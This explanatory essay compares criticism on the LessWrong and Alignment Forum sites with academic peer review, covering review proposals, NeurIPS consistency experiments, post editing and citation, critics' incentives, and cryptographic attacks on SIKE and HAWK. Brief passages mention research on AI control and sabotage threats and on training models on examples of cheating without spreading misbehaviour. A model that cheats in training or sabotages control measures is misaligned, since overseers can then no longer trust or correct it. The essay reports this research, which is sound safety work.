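After the first review, one of the organisers suggested a similar process for alignment research, where people disagree about what counts as progress. The organiser expected a ranking to cause more trouble there because more depended on it. In the first review, one voter had marked down a mediocre essay mainly because of concerns about its author. The organiser blamed the design, which combined truth, usefulness and reputation in a single vote, and thought an alignment review might work better as a survey with its results in random order and any prizes awarded a decade or more later, as with the Nobel Prize.

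The organiser sketched four versions:

- The Alignment Forum could review only its own posts. This was the safest choice, but it would miss any important work published elsewhere.
- A new body, separate from the Forum, could represent researchers from every part of the field.
- The Forum could review the whole field and recruit outside researchers to take part. The organiser liked this version best.
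- The Forum could review the whole field by its own members' standards.

A researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to having the Forum judge outsiders' work. The researcher divided the field into two camps, "MIRI-rationalist vs. everyone else", while apologising for the label. In the researcher's view, both camps' work might be useful, but neither camp understood well why the other's work might help, and neither expected it to. If so, one camp's ratings of the other's research would have little connection with how useful it was, and newcomers would believe them anyway.

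Membership figures partly supported the objection. CHAI had about ten graduate students as well as professors and other staff, but this CHAI researcher counted only two people there as really part of the Forum. OpenAI had one member, Paul Christiano, and DeepMind had one, Richard Ngo. Someone had suggested giving each organisation an equal block of votes, but Ngo would then have cast all of DeepMind's votes, and the researcher thought Ngo was closer to the MIRI view than his average colleague at DeepMind. Recruiting more people would also be hard, because the researcher expected most of them to say the review wasn't worth their time.

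The organiser compared the plan to GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors who share its goals. Most charities aren't trying to meet GiveWell's standards, but its judgements are still useful because it explains those standards. The researcher answered that charities should be accountable to their donors, but that research on catastrophic risks should be accountable to reality, and the Forum's opinion was a poor substitute for that. The researcher compared the plan to asking biologists to decide which physics papers to publish. The organiser thought it would be more like a few biologists starting an odd physics journal, which other people could ignore.

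Another participant asked why one camp shouldn't openly recommend work it found valuable, since anything said in public can mislead a beginner and people who think a judgement is wrong can argue against it. The researcher didn't much object to recommendations but thought a ranking was different. More people would read a ranking than would read an argument in the comments, a formal process would make it look like the verdict of the field, and no other public evaluation of this work existed. The researcher added that counterarguments take a long time to make and that people rarely leave the camp whose ideas they met first.

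This is a strong argument against the fourth version, in which voters who don't understand a line of work would score it. It is much weaker against written reviews, where readers can see the reviewer's assumptions and decide whether they share them.

A more modest version of the idea appeared in January 2023, when *Review AI Alignment posts* asked alignment researchers to use the ordinary LessWrong review as a trial. Its author had often heard people wish for more reviewing, but hesitated to create "something very official and central" while the field had so few shared standards. Users had already nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021, and the leading posts included the Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge.

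The post mentioned conversations with Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, about the need for review. Both said they weren't optimistic. Shah expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether the work was worth doing and say little about its details. He had spent a total of about six months on such disagreements, and thought the main difficulty was how to make progress on them.

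A supporter of the trial answered that Shah and Shlegeris could review only the research they thought promising, and that a thoughtful review was useful even if few other people wrote one. The supporter added that if the top posts were controversial, the Forum could publish them with short dissenting notes so that everyone would know about the disagreement. Shah replied that everyone already knew, and that outside small groups of like-minded researchers it was hard to find any work whose value wasn't in dispute.

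Shah had also written that reviewers would need to reason better than the authors. Someone pointed out that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah accepted this, but still didn't expect reviewers to catch many problems.

LessWrong has since adopted parts of these proposals within its general review. Wentworth's essay beside the winning post on AI control is much like the dissenting notes the supporter had in mind. In December 2024 the team also made it easier to nominate work published elsewhere, because it wanted the review to cover the whole literature on AI safety. But LessWrong users still do the voting, so the researcher from CHAI could make the same objection today. In the vote on 2023 posts, a guide to interior decorating came 27th, while *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential interpretability paper from Anthropic, came 74th.

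## How rigorous forum criticism is compared with peer review

LessWrong likens its Annual Review to peer review, and the Alignment Forum's founders hoped to improve on what a journal could offer. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student in AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, rejected the comparison in an essay he wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. He argued that comments and votes on the forums don't count as peer review, and that policymakers can reasonably ignore AI safety work until academics have reviewed it.

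### Cohen's argument

Cohen suggested several explanations for the difference. Commenters often aren't experts. They can't stop publication, so authors take their concerns less seriously. If an author and a commenter are still arguing six replies down, the post stands and nobody reads the argument. The community also takes for granted some claims that nobody has defended rigorously enough to satisfy outsiders.

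He wrote that neither he nor his readers knew which of these explanations mattered, and he didn't rest his case on them. His main argument was that many communities have wanted the best way to find the truth together, and that peer review has spread to practically every academic discipline. A small group that believes it has something better should therefore expect to be wrong, even if it can't see why.

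Peer review could have spread for other reasons. Universities need an easy way to decide whom to hire, and a list of reviewed papers provides one. Cohen answered that people would have no reason to respect reviewed work unless reviewers were at least partly separating good work from bad.

He also defined peer review broadly enough to include the acceptance of Einstein's general relativity, because the physicists who could follow the theory came to agree that it was correct. By that definition, a forum could provide peer review too, if everyone with the relevant expertise took part. The Alignment Forum limits direct participation to "deeply established researchers", according to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* This limit partly answers the complaint about expertise but strengthens the complaint about shared assumptions, since people usually become members because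 existing members like their work.

Cohen described how such a group could come to accept a false claim. Someone writes an essay that makes the claim intuitive, and readers say the claim is worth looking into. Others hear this so often that they decide the claim is probably plausible, and then people start projects that assume it is true. His example was the belief that a very advanced AI system trained to imitate people would probably kill everyone. He thought this belief was false and knew of no peer-reviewed arguments for it, though he knew of some for a similar conclusion about systems trained by reward. He acknowledged that he hadn't shown a large part of the field's unreviewed work to be wrong.

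He gave researchers and policymakers different advice. He thought researchers should read unreviewed claims that would be important if true and try to turn them into papers, but should be very reluctant to base their worldview on a claim that repeatedly failed review.

### A theorem that drew one comment

Cohen illustrated the forums' lack of interest in academic work with his own theorem, which he had published at a leading conference on AI theory. In his summary, a certain kind of agent will not aim to kill everyone if its designers set one parameter high enough, and it will still reach at least human-level intelligence. He was sure that most AI safety researchers would have predicted that such a theorem would never appear in the academic literature. Yet the Alignment Forum post about it had 22 upvotes and one comment. He worried that the example would sound like a personal grievance, but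 thought the weak response needed explaining.

In the top-voted comment on his essay, a reader offered an explanation. The reader wanted to see more work like Cohen's and had put one of his other papers on a syllabus, but thought he had oversold this result. According to the comment, the theorem requires an agent that updates its beliefs in a particular way and starts with a set of possible beliefs that includes the right ones. It also requires a human mentor with access to "the ground truth of the universe". The commenter thought this was a typical failing of academic work, in which researchers make assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable and end up with a result of little relevance. Another reader replied that the paper at least states its assumptions, whereas most work relies on equally strong ones without saying so.

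Cohen answered that the theorem assumes nothing about the mentor, who could be a two-year-old or a corpse. He accepted that some of the agent's features make it impractical to compute, but said that computer scientists make impractical designs practical all the time. He was bothered that nobody had tried to find out whether the obstacles could be overcome.

The commenter added a note that Cohen disputed the point about the mentor. The commenter still held that the system is only as safe as its mentor. Cohen replied that, according to one of the paper's corollaries, the agent won't aim to kill everyone even if the mentor would. He asked whether the commenter was satisfied, and the exchange ended there.

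Anyone with enough mathematics could settle the point about the mentor by reading the corollary. Cohen thought the comment's errors were so easy to verify that its votes mystified him. The votes don't show how many voters had checked the comment, and the commenter thought very few people in the community had the background to do so.

The rest of the dispute was about how much a theorem on an idealised agent matters when nobody can build the agent. Academic reviewers could accept the proof without settling this, and forum readers may have been right to find the result less exciting than Cohen did. But he got a detailed public explanation only after he complained, and it appeared in the comments on an essay about something else.

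### Shah's doubts about forum reviewers

Rohin Shah, who took part in the 2023 discussion about reviewing alignment posts, shared some of Cohen's dissatisfaction. He had often complained that alignment work was conceptually confused or stated its points without arguing for them, but he didn't expect forum reviews to fix these problems.

He based his prediction that reviewers would mostly repeat old disagreements on the comments people were already writing. He wrote that these comments didn't seem to engage very well with the details of posts, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine-learning paper. He added that he wasn't confident about any of this and had thought about it very little.

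Another participant suggested that each review have separate sections on the importance of the research and its methods, and thought academic reviewers generally covered both. Shah agreed that they did in principle, but said they usually focused mostly on details. To assess importance, they check that a paper addresses a problem the field already cares about and adds something new. Academics generally consider a review bad if it dismisses a paper as insignificant without a convincing explanation.

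Peer review works in a field that has already agreed on which problems matter. Alignment researchers haven't agreed on that, so a forum reviewer who considers an agenda hopeless has little reason to spend a day checking one of its experiments.

Shah did accept the objection that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the authors, not fewer. Suppose an author makes 100 errors in a draft and removes 80 of them. A weaker reviewer, who would have noticed only 60 of the original 100, receives the draft with 20 errors left. If the reviewer's oversights are unrelated to the author's, the reviewer should find about 12 of them (60%). But if the reviewer overlooks everything the author overlooked, the reviewer finds none.

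The reviewer is equally capable in both cases, so a lot depends on whether reviewers and authors have the same blind spots. This makes Cohen's complaint about shared assumptions more serious, because people who learned a subject from the same essays may overlook the same errors. Outsiders are more likely to make different mistakes, but if they don't know the subject they will also raise false alarms. The person who made the objection to Shah accepted that too many false alarms make reviews useless.

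### Why researchers avoid conferences and journals

In the same discussion, someone who was considering starting a journal for alignment research listed the problems with existing journals. They are slow, and researchers consider a four-month wait good. They have few reviewers who know alignment, so reviewers complain about things that don't matter, and many reviews show little effort. Many alignment researchers have also never learned to write the kind of paper that machine-learning conferences accept, and a few bad experiences discourage them.

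David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, says that when he urged people outside academia to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning venues, they told him it seemed like a lot of work.

The complaint that peer review is slow is accurate. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the 2021 NeurIPS review process, which they chaired. Submissions closed on 28 May and authors learned the decisions on 28 September, four months later. The forum argument over *The Hot Mess of AI* produced an objection, a correction and a promise of revisions in about eight days.

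Some evidence also supports the complaint about effort. NeurIPS needed more than 8,000 reviewers in 2021 and didn't pay them. Reviewers rated their confidence in each review from 1 to 5, and could choose 3, "fairly confident", without having carefully checked the mathematics.

Cohen responded to the complaint about reviewers who don't understand alignment by citing his own published argument that advanced AI would probably cause human extinction under certain conditions. It had passed peer review at a venue backed by the AAAI, a major AI society. This shows that work on the subject can get through peer review, but one success doesn't show how often other people's papers are rejected for bad reasons.

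The difficulty probably varies by research agenda. One alignment researcher described peer review as a basic check that work is new, clearly explained and above some minimum quality, at least in areas that reviewers already care about. He thought interpretability was becoming one of those areas, while agent foundations, which conference reviewers rarely see, clearly wasn't.

Cohen also argued that checking claims and building agreement always takes work, so peer review isn't necessarily inefficient just because researchers find it burdensome. This is right about the hours a person needs to check a proof, but less convincing about the wait or the time spent learning the conventions of machine-learning papers. One participant estimated that learning these conventions takes up much of the first year or two of a doctorate, but thought much of the training was useful in itself.

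Some researchers think they already get enough criticism by sending drafts to colleagues. The person considering a journal doubted this. Authors will tend to ask for too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is unpleasant to receive and takes effort to use, and colleagues will tend to offer too little because careful criticism takes effort to give. Others have since tried paying reviewers.

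### Two committees judging the same papers

Cohen's case for peer review assumes that reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones. NeurIPS has twice tested how often two groups of its reviewers reach the same decision.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisit the experiment they ran as conference chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and split the reviewers into two groups. Each group reviewed the chosen papers independently, and 166 papers completed the process.

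In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues again chose a tenth of the papers at random. They assigned each paper twice the usual number of reviewers, then split the reviewers at random between two copies of it. The committees didn't know about the experiment, but the authors did and had to answer both sets of reviews.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers in the results | 166 | 882 |
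| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Rate expected if both committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The rates for random choice come from a short calculation. If each committee accepts a paper with probability p, they disagree when one accepts and the other rejects:

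P(disagree) = 2p(1 − p)

Two committees that each accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate of 22.7% would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or about 35.1%, of them. The real committees disagreed about a third less often, but rerunning the process would still have replaced half of the accepted papers.

The 23.0% figure also slightly understates how often the committees disagreed. The 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their initial reviews, and the calculation counts these as agreements. Among the other 764, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

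Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Counting near misses as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate to 16.0%. But the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the senior reviewers of disputed papers what the other committee had written. The reviewers said the paper could have been accepted or rejected in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Some of the remaining disputes were about the value of a contribution, much like the forum arguments about worth.

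In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. This supports the objection to Shah, because groups drawn at random from the same pool of reviewers noticed different errors. It also means a paper can pass peer review with a mistake that other reviewers would have caught. Four papers that one committee had accepted had what the organisers considered a fatal flaw, and the conference rejected them. The results don't include errors that both committees missed.

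Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to estimate how much of the disagreement came from personal opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer j gave to paper i as

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where fᵢ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, bⱼ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and εᵢⱼ is the reviewer's own opinion of that particular paper. After they adjusted for generosity, shared quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores, with variances of 1.28 and 1.27.

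Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Higher review scores went with more citations among rejected papers, but not among 414 accepted papers. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, though, and an influential paper can be wrong.

If this holds for alignment, peer review could partly do what Cohen wants. A policymaker who reads only reviewed work would avoid many weak papers, but couldn't conclude much from the fact that a particular paper was rejected. Rejected papers can also still enter the literature, as more than a third of those NeurIPS rejected in 2014 did when they later appeared in other high-quality venues.

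More recent evidence is similar. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimated from 134,912 public reviews that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of ICLR papers, depending on the year, between 2017 and 2025. These estimates are probably a little low. When Huang used the ICLR data to simulate the 2021 NeurIPS committees, matching their number of reviewers and acceptance rate, the simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers. The real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision. Huang found no reliable sign that decisions had become more arbitrary as submissions grew about 24-fold. The two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements.

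*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) makes a wider comparison, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Independent reviewers ranked pairs of papers in the same order 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

*APRES* (2026) describes a test modelled on the NeurIPS experiments and reports that AI evaluations could be much more consistent than human ones. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would always agree if they both chose papers by the number of references.

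Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on a forum, so there is no disagreement rate to compare with the NeurIPS results. Running one would be difficult because forum readers usually see the score and earlier comments before they write their own. The NeurIPS results show that peer review is noisy, but not that forum criticism is less noisy.

### Posts that get no criticism

A conference guarantees that a submission gets readers. When NeurIPS released its initial reviews in 2021, 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews. A forum post may get a hundred comments or none.

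The best test would be to count the comments on every Alignment Forum post from one month of 2026 and see how many criticise a detail. No such figure is available. The nearest substitute is a count of comments on LessWrong posts, regardless of what the comments say or whether the posts also appeared on the Alignment Forum.

LessWrong (2026) lists 50 posts from 4 to 7 January with their comment counts, and LessWrong's list for 16 to 19 January has another 50. Of these 100 posts, 33 had no comments and 52 had two or fewer. The average of 6.7 is misleading because three posts had 250 of the 667 comments. The post with the most comments, 153, was a personal essay about misanthropy.

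Posts about alignment were just as uneven. The six below show the range and are not a random sample.

| LessWrong post, January 2026 | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment* | 106 | 12 |
| *Broadening the training set for alignment* | 40 | 11 |
| *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* | 41 | 3 |
| *Understanding Trust: Project Update* | 66 | 0 |
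| *Should control down-weight negative net-sabotage-value threats?* | 35 | 0 |
| *Testing few-shot coup probes* | 7 | 0 |

Karma is a poor guide to how much scrutiny a post has had. *Understanding Trust* had more karma than *Broadening the training set* but no comments, so a newcomer couldn't tell whether readers had checked it and found nothing wrong or were just pleased to see it.

Well-known posts don't always have much visible discussion either. In early 2026, the ten posts in the AI Alignment Forum's *Recommendations* list each showed between 2 and 144 comments. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* had the most, and the forecast *AI 2027* had the fewest, despite 191 karma. Comments by non-members stay on LessWrong unless someone promotes them, so the low count probably doesn't mean that people ignored *AI 2027*. But a researcher who read only the Alignment Forum would have seen almost none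 of the criticism of it.

A short thread can also contain the kind of comment Shah thought was rare. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (Jozdien, 2026) tested a way to train a model on examples of cheating without making it misbehave more generally. The method adds an instruction asking for the cheating during training, so that the model treats the cheating as something the user wanted. Simple instructions had worked in earlier experiments with crude examples, but they didn't work with more realistic cheating. Jozdien succeeded only with a long prompt based on the one used to generate the examples.

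A commenter pointed out that the long prompt might have made the model learn less of everything. In that case general misbehaviour would fall even if the instruction hadn't changed how the model interpreted the cheating. The commenter suggested plotting intended learning against unintended learning and running extra experiments to test whether the prompt's length was responsible. A good conference reviewer might have asked for the same things. LessWrong listed only four comments on the post, so one reader who knows the methods and is willing to write can raise a useful objection even without a large audience.

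The most thorough forum criticism, such as the 2023 critique of natural abstractions, probably goes further than most conference reviewers have time for. But authors can't count on getting it, and outsiders may find it especially hard to get. One researcher gave a probability of over 90% that an outsider's argument about the impossibility of controlling advanced AI was crankery, while admitting that he didn't understand it. He said the argument was hard to read and his estimate gave him good reason not to try. Someone replied that such quick judgements by insiders can create an echo chamber, and asked what would happen if the unlikely possibility turned out to be true. The researcher may well have been right, but a conference would normally have assigned the argument to several reviewers, who would have had to give reasons for rejecting it.

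## What is kept on record and what critics gain

Forum users can rewrite their posts years after publishing them, and can sometimes delete the comments that made the changes necessary. Someone who cites a post may never learn about the edits or deletions.

### Editing and deletion

LessWrong's developers built a version system when MIRI published new editions of Yudkowsky's early essays. Many of the old comments complained about passages that the new editions had fixed. In this system, a major update marks earlier comments as outdated, a minor update adds information but leaves them relevant, and a patch fixes something small, like a typo. Readers could open past versions through an icon beside the date, and the developers wanted people to be able to link to a version that would never change.

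However, an edit left no visible history unless the author chose to record it. The system also covered only those essays at first. The team planned to extend it to everyone, but the *LessWrong FAQ* doesn't explain how to see earlier versions of an ordinary published post. It mentions stored revisions only as help for writers who have lost a draft.

Readers often depend on the author to disclose changes to a post. When David Johnston corrected RobertM's rebuttal of the "hot mess" paper, RobertM credited him in a note at the top. Another author could have changed the sentence without saying so, which would have made Johnston's comment look like a misreading.

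Authors can also delete other people's comments. They need 50 karma to do this on a personal blog post and 2,000 on a post that moderators have promoted to the front page. They can leave a public notice with a reason, or delete a whole thread "without a trace", which removes every reply. The site automatically sends people the text of their deleted comments, so a critic doesn't lose the work, but existing links to the exchange stop working.

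One reader of the FAQ pointed out that a public moderation log shows deletions and bans, and someone replied that the FAQ would soon mention the log. The log mainly helps people who already suspect that a comment is missing.

LessWrong's moderators rarely remove whole posts, though in the most severe cases they can move a post back to its author's drafts. They have said that authors always keep access to their deleted material, and that moderators can often "unlist" a post instead, so that people with the link can still read and discuss it. One reader asked for LessWrong's FAQ to cover whether people can delete their own posts, but it has no entry on this. The Alignment Forum shares almost all of LessWrong's features, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, so the same gaps affect alignment research there.

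### Finding and citing a post

Each post has a unique code in its web address, and a link to a single comment adds a second code. These codes are enough for another forum user to find the post or comment, but they are less durable than a DOI, the registered identifier that academic publishers use, which can keep pointing to a work after it moves to a different website.

In *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a short post from January 2023, a user asked for an easy way to cite posts in academic papers. MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, gave its readers a citation to copy. Neel Nanda replied that LessWrong could easily add this, but that it would be much less useful unless Google Scholar found the posts. The writer Gwern had solved that problem on his own website by adding a few hidden lines to each page with its title, author and date.

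The citation tool was still missing when Yalvacer raised the subject again in *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*. Yalvacer suspected that the inconvenience was part of the reason reports for policymakers largely ignore research on the two sites. Someone who apparently worked on LessWrong's code offered to accept the feature if a volunteer wrote it. Another user replied that a basic citation would be enough, but noted that some authors publish under usernames, so a formal citation might credit a pseudonym.

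The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum runs on the same software and has had similar trouble. When one user checked, Google Scholar listed only about 48 links from the site, which has thousands of posts, and some had the wrong titles (*Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*). An academic suggested that Google had found these posts because papers cited them. If so, a post would have to be cited before most researchers could find it.

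Whether Google Scholar and similar databases list a criticism affects who hears about it. A former research consultant who summarised evidence for industry and government said that those summaries almost always left out anything the databases didn't list. Such a consultant would miss flawed forum posts, which does no harm, but would also miss forum critiques of listed papers.

The record also depends on one nonprofit, Lightcone. In its funding application on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, Oliver Habryka wrote that MIRI had stopped maintaining LessWrong around 2012 and that by 2016 the site was "basically dead". He rebuilt its software from scratch in 2017. Yudkowsky's essays survived, and a team member has since promised not to let the site's data get lost. But when a user wanted to archive everything, that team member warned that collecting all the posts and comments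 and reassembling them correctly would be a hassle, and recommended the Internet Archive or something similar. Much of the criticism is in the comments, which make the site harder to archive.

### How a correction fails to reach the next reader

Suppose a researcher finds a useful claim in a post and cites the post in a paper. Someone has shown in the fiftieth comment that the claim is false, and the author has agreed but has not changed the post. The researcher may have read the post before the correction appeared, or may not have read the comments. People who read the paper have even less reason to look through them. If they cite the paper instead of the post, their own readers would have to follow the citation to the paper, and from there to the post and its comments, to find the correction.

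A correction can also appear separately from the work it corrects. Someone citing John Wentworth's 2022 update on natural abstractions would have had to read the critique by Lawrence Chan and colleagues to learn that a proof mentioned in the update was wrong.

Nobody appears to have traced a complete case in which a later paper cites an alignment post and leaves out the main criticism of it. The "Waluigi effect", named after a villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi, may be such a case. In this effect, training a language model to have a good property, such as helpfulness, can make it easier to get the opposite behaviour out of it. Cleo Nardo described it in March 2023 in a LessWrong post that received 645 points and 188 comments. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites Nardo and describes the effect as an "empirical phenomenon".

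A follow-up forum post, *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, distinguishes the effect from two other claims that Nardo made. One, which the post calls a conjecture, is that once a model starts playing the bad character, it tends to get stuck there.

The 2025 paper's definition covers only the modest claim, so this passage doesn't present the conjecture as a finding. But someone who follows the citation will reach a long post that combines the effect with more speculative ideas, and will need the other post to tell them apart. A mistake could spread this way, though this example doesn't show that one did. People also cite forum posts loosely, as in another citation in the same passage that lists the author as "AI Alignment Forum".

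### What people do about it

The easiest remedy is to link directly to an important comment, but a writer can only do this after finding it. GreaterWrong's list of later links to a post can lead readers to a critique that the post's author never mentioned. LessWrong displays well-received reviews beside winning posts, but most posts never win.

Wiki pages can bring a scattered discussion together. LessWrong's page on the *Waluigi Effect* summarises the idea, gives examples and possible causes, and links to Nardo's post. Wiki pages can also have a public edit history, which ordinary posts often lack. On the EA Forum, the history of the entry about the Alignment Forum shows each version's number and date and how much the text grew or shrank. But a volunteer has to notice a criticism and add it to the wiki, and readers who follow a citation will land on the post instead.

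GreaterWrong is a mirror that shows the same content as LessWrong, so it probably can't be relied on to keep what LessWrong removes. A dated copy in an outside archive can show what a thread contained on a certain day, if someone saved it before the material was removed.

Authors can also put their work on arXiv, where Google Scholar indexes it and citations can accumulate. David Manheim did this with an expanded version of a forum post by Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim for it. The paper received seven citations in its first year and about 50 more afterwards. Manheim estimated that extending and polishing it took about a hundred hours.

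Turning a forum post into a paper typically takes much longer than writing the post. Issa Rice wrote one post in perhaps 20 hours, then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper, and Manheim spent another 20 to 60 hours on it. They thought the added figures, citations and text improved on the post, but they saw less value in the time spent on academic style and page margins.

ArXiv's moderators may also reject a submission. They rejected Nanda's well-regarded post on how small networks suddenly learn to generalise, first as a plain PDF and then, without explaining why, as a properly typeset version. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, advised that a blog post that took less than 300 hours probably shouldn't go on arXiv. By that standard, a quick rebuttal like RobertM's doesn't belong there, and neither does a comment, however good.

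Reposting a forum post as a paper can even make the original problem worse, because the paper makes the author's claims permanent and citable while the objections stay under the forum post unless the author adds them to the paper.

### What a critic can earn

The most immediate reward for critics is karma, which gives their later votes more weight. But a well-liked personal essay earns karma just as a careful refutation does, and karma has little use outside the site.

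A forum critic gets public credit, which an anonymous conference reviewer doesn't, so a good comment can improve its writer's reputation as well as help the author it corrects. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, someone who had moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". The same commenter pointed out that experts discuss journal articles in private, whereas blog readers discuss posts in public.

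The best-known example is probably Gwern. Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, said in an interview that Gwern might have had the best record of predicting AI since about 2019. Habryka quoted this in his application on Manifund. He also wrote that when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, many people shared Gwern's LessWrong comments as the best explanation of what was going on.

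Habryka was asking for money, so he had reason to choose impressive examples. Gwern also has a popular website, and neither example involves criticism of alignment research. The examples show that comments can reach influential people, but an unknown researcher who finds an error in someone's proof shouldn't expect the same reach.

The evidence that criticism leads to jobs is weaker still. Habryka's application quotes Evan Hubinger as saying that a forum post explaining Paul Christiano's research agenda was a major reason he came to work on it. Others quoted there, including Rohin Shah and Wentworth, credited posts with helping them understand a problem. These posts influenced their readers' research and sometimes their careers, but that isn't evidence that employers hire people for writing good critiques. It is unclear how much weight employers and grant-makers give to forum criticism, so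 a critic deciding whether to spend a month on a critique has to guess.

### What it costs

The main drawback of writing criticism is the time it takes. Shah estimates that public criticism takes far more time than private feedback, and Chan and colleagues had to do some of Wentworth's mathematics for him before they could criticise it.

Criticism can also damage working relationships. After reading a critique of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one EA Forum user wondered how it felt to receive such criticism. Several prominent people in the effective altruism movement had told the user that they hated posting on the forum and were scared of the comments. Critics in a small field may later want to work with the people they have upset, or need their support for a grant.

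A critic may end up with nothing to put on an academic CV. The researcher who urged people to move their posts to arXiv worried that an outsider could build a little on a forum post and claim the whole contribution, because forum posts might not count. Critics are at even greater risk of losing credit. If their objection is good, the author can fix the mistake and publish a better paper, crediting the critic at most in the acknowledgements.

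### Prizes for reviews

The EA Forum offered money for criticism when it first copied LessWrong's review. In December 2021 it invited users to judge every post from before that year and offered up to $15,000 in prizes: $5,000 for the top posts, up to $5,000 for authors who updated their posts during the review, and up to $5,000 for the best reviews. Moderators and experienced authors were to choose the best reviews.

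Paying authors to update their posts was a sensible addition. Even an excellent review may have no effect on a post whose author has moved on to other work, so a prize for revision rewards the person who can fix the text.

The review prizes were small compared with the work involved. Users had nominated 573 posts by the last day of nominations. If people had written one careful review for only a tenth of these, at the eight hours that one LessWrong reviewer spent, the total would have been

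57 × 8 = 456 hours,

and $5,000 would have paid about $11 an hour. The prizes went only to the best reviews, so most reviewers would have earned nothing.

Users considered whether writing a review would be worth their time. One wanted to write a thorough negative review of a moderately popular post, but only if the post had received many votes in the first round. This user later complained that hidden vote totals made it hard to choose a post. Telling reviewers which weak posts were doing well would have cost the organisers much less than another $5,000.

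### SIKE, where the criticism became the prize-winning paper

Cryptographers reward criticism much more directly, since breaking a well-known scheme is a publishable result. SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over an open connection, designed to be safe even from quantum computers. On 5 July 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) moved SIKE into the fourth round of its process for choosing quantum-resistant standards.

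On 30 July, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, broke the protocol SIKE depended on. Each party takes a secret route through a large network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves and publishes the endpoint. They must also publish extra information to arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru combined this information with a theorem from 1997 to work out the secret route. Their program broke the smallest standard version of SIKE in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

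Other people could run the program, and some soon wrote their own versions. By 8 August, Giacomo Pope of the security company NCC Group had described one of these in an informal blog post, *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (Pope, 2022). He later added a link to a longer, citable technical write-up in the Cryptology ePrint Archive, the field's preprint collection.

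Pope's work on the program also led to a collaboration with Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale, who had independently found a different attack. Pope (2023) reports in *Eurocrypt 2023* that their joint paper and another by Damien Robert received honourable mentions at Eurocrypt, a leading cryptography conference. Castryck and Decru won the Best Paper Award. The organisers put all three attacks into one plenary session so that everyone at the conference could attend.

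The record is also well kept. The archive's page for the original preprint gives its number, the date it arrived, a citation and a link to every version. Castryck and Decru revised it four times, most recently to fix a typo. The conference version was published in the proceedings as *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023). Researchers can still look up what the first version claimed in July 2022, which is often impossible with a forum post.

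### HAWK, withdrawn the next day

In July 2026, an attack on HAWK led to an even faster public decision. HAWK was a candidate in a separate NIST process for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. A researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography occasionally guided it.

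HAWK hides a secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that finding a certain extra symmetry in the lattice would give an attacker a much easier problem to solve, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had a usable one until Claude found it.

The Hacker News (2026) reports estimates of the work an attacker would need before and after the discovery. HAWK-256 is a small version meant as a target for researchers, and the two larger versions were proposed for real use.

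| Version | Work before | Work after | Work reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | About 67 million |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | About 4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | About 10³² |

The two larger versions were still impractical to attack. But on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the result, HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew it from consideration. They said obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameter size, would leave HAWK uncompetitive. NIST then marked HAWK as withdrawn.

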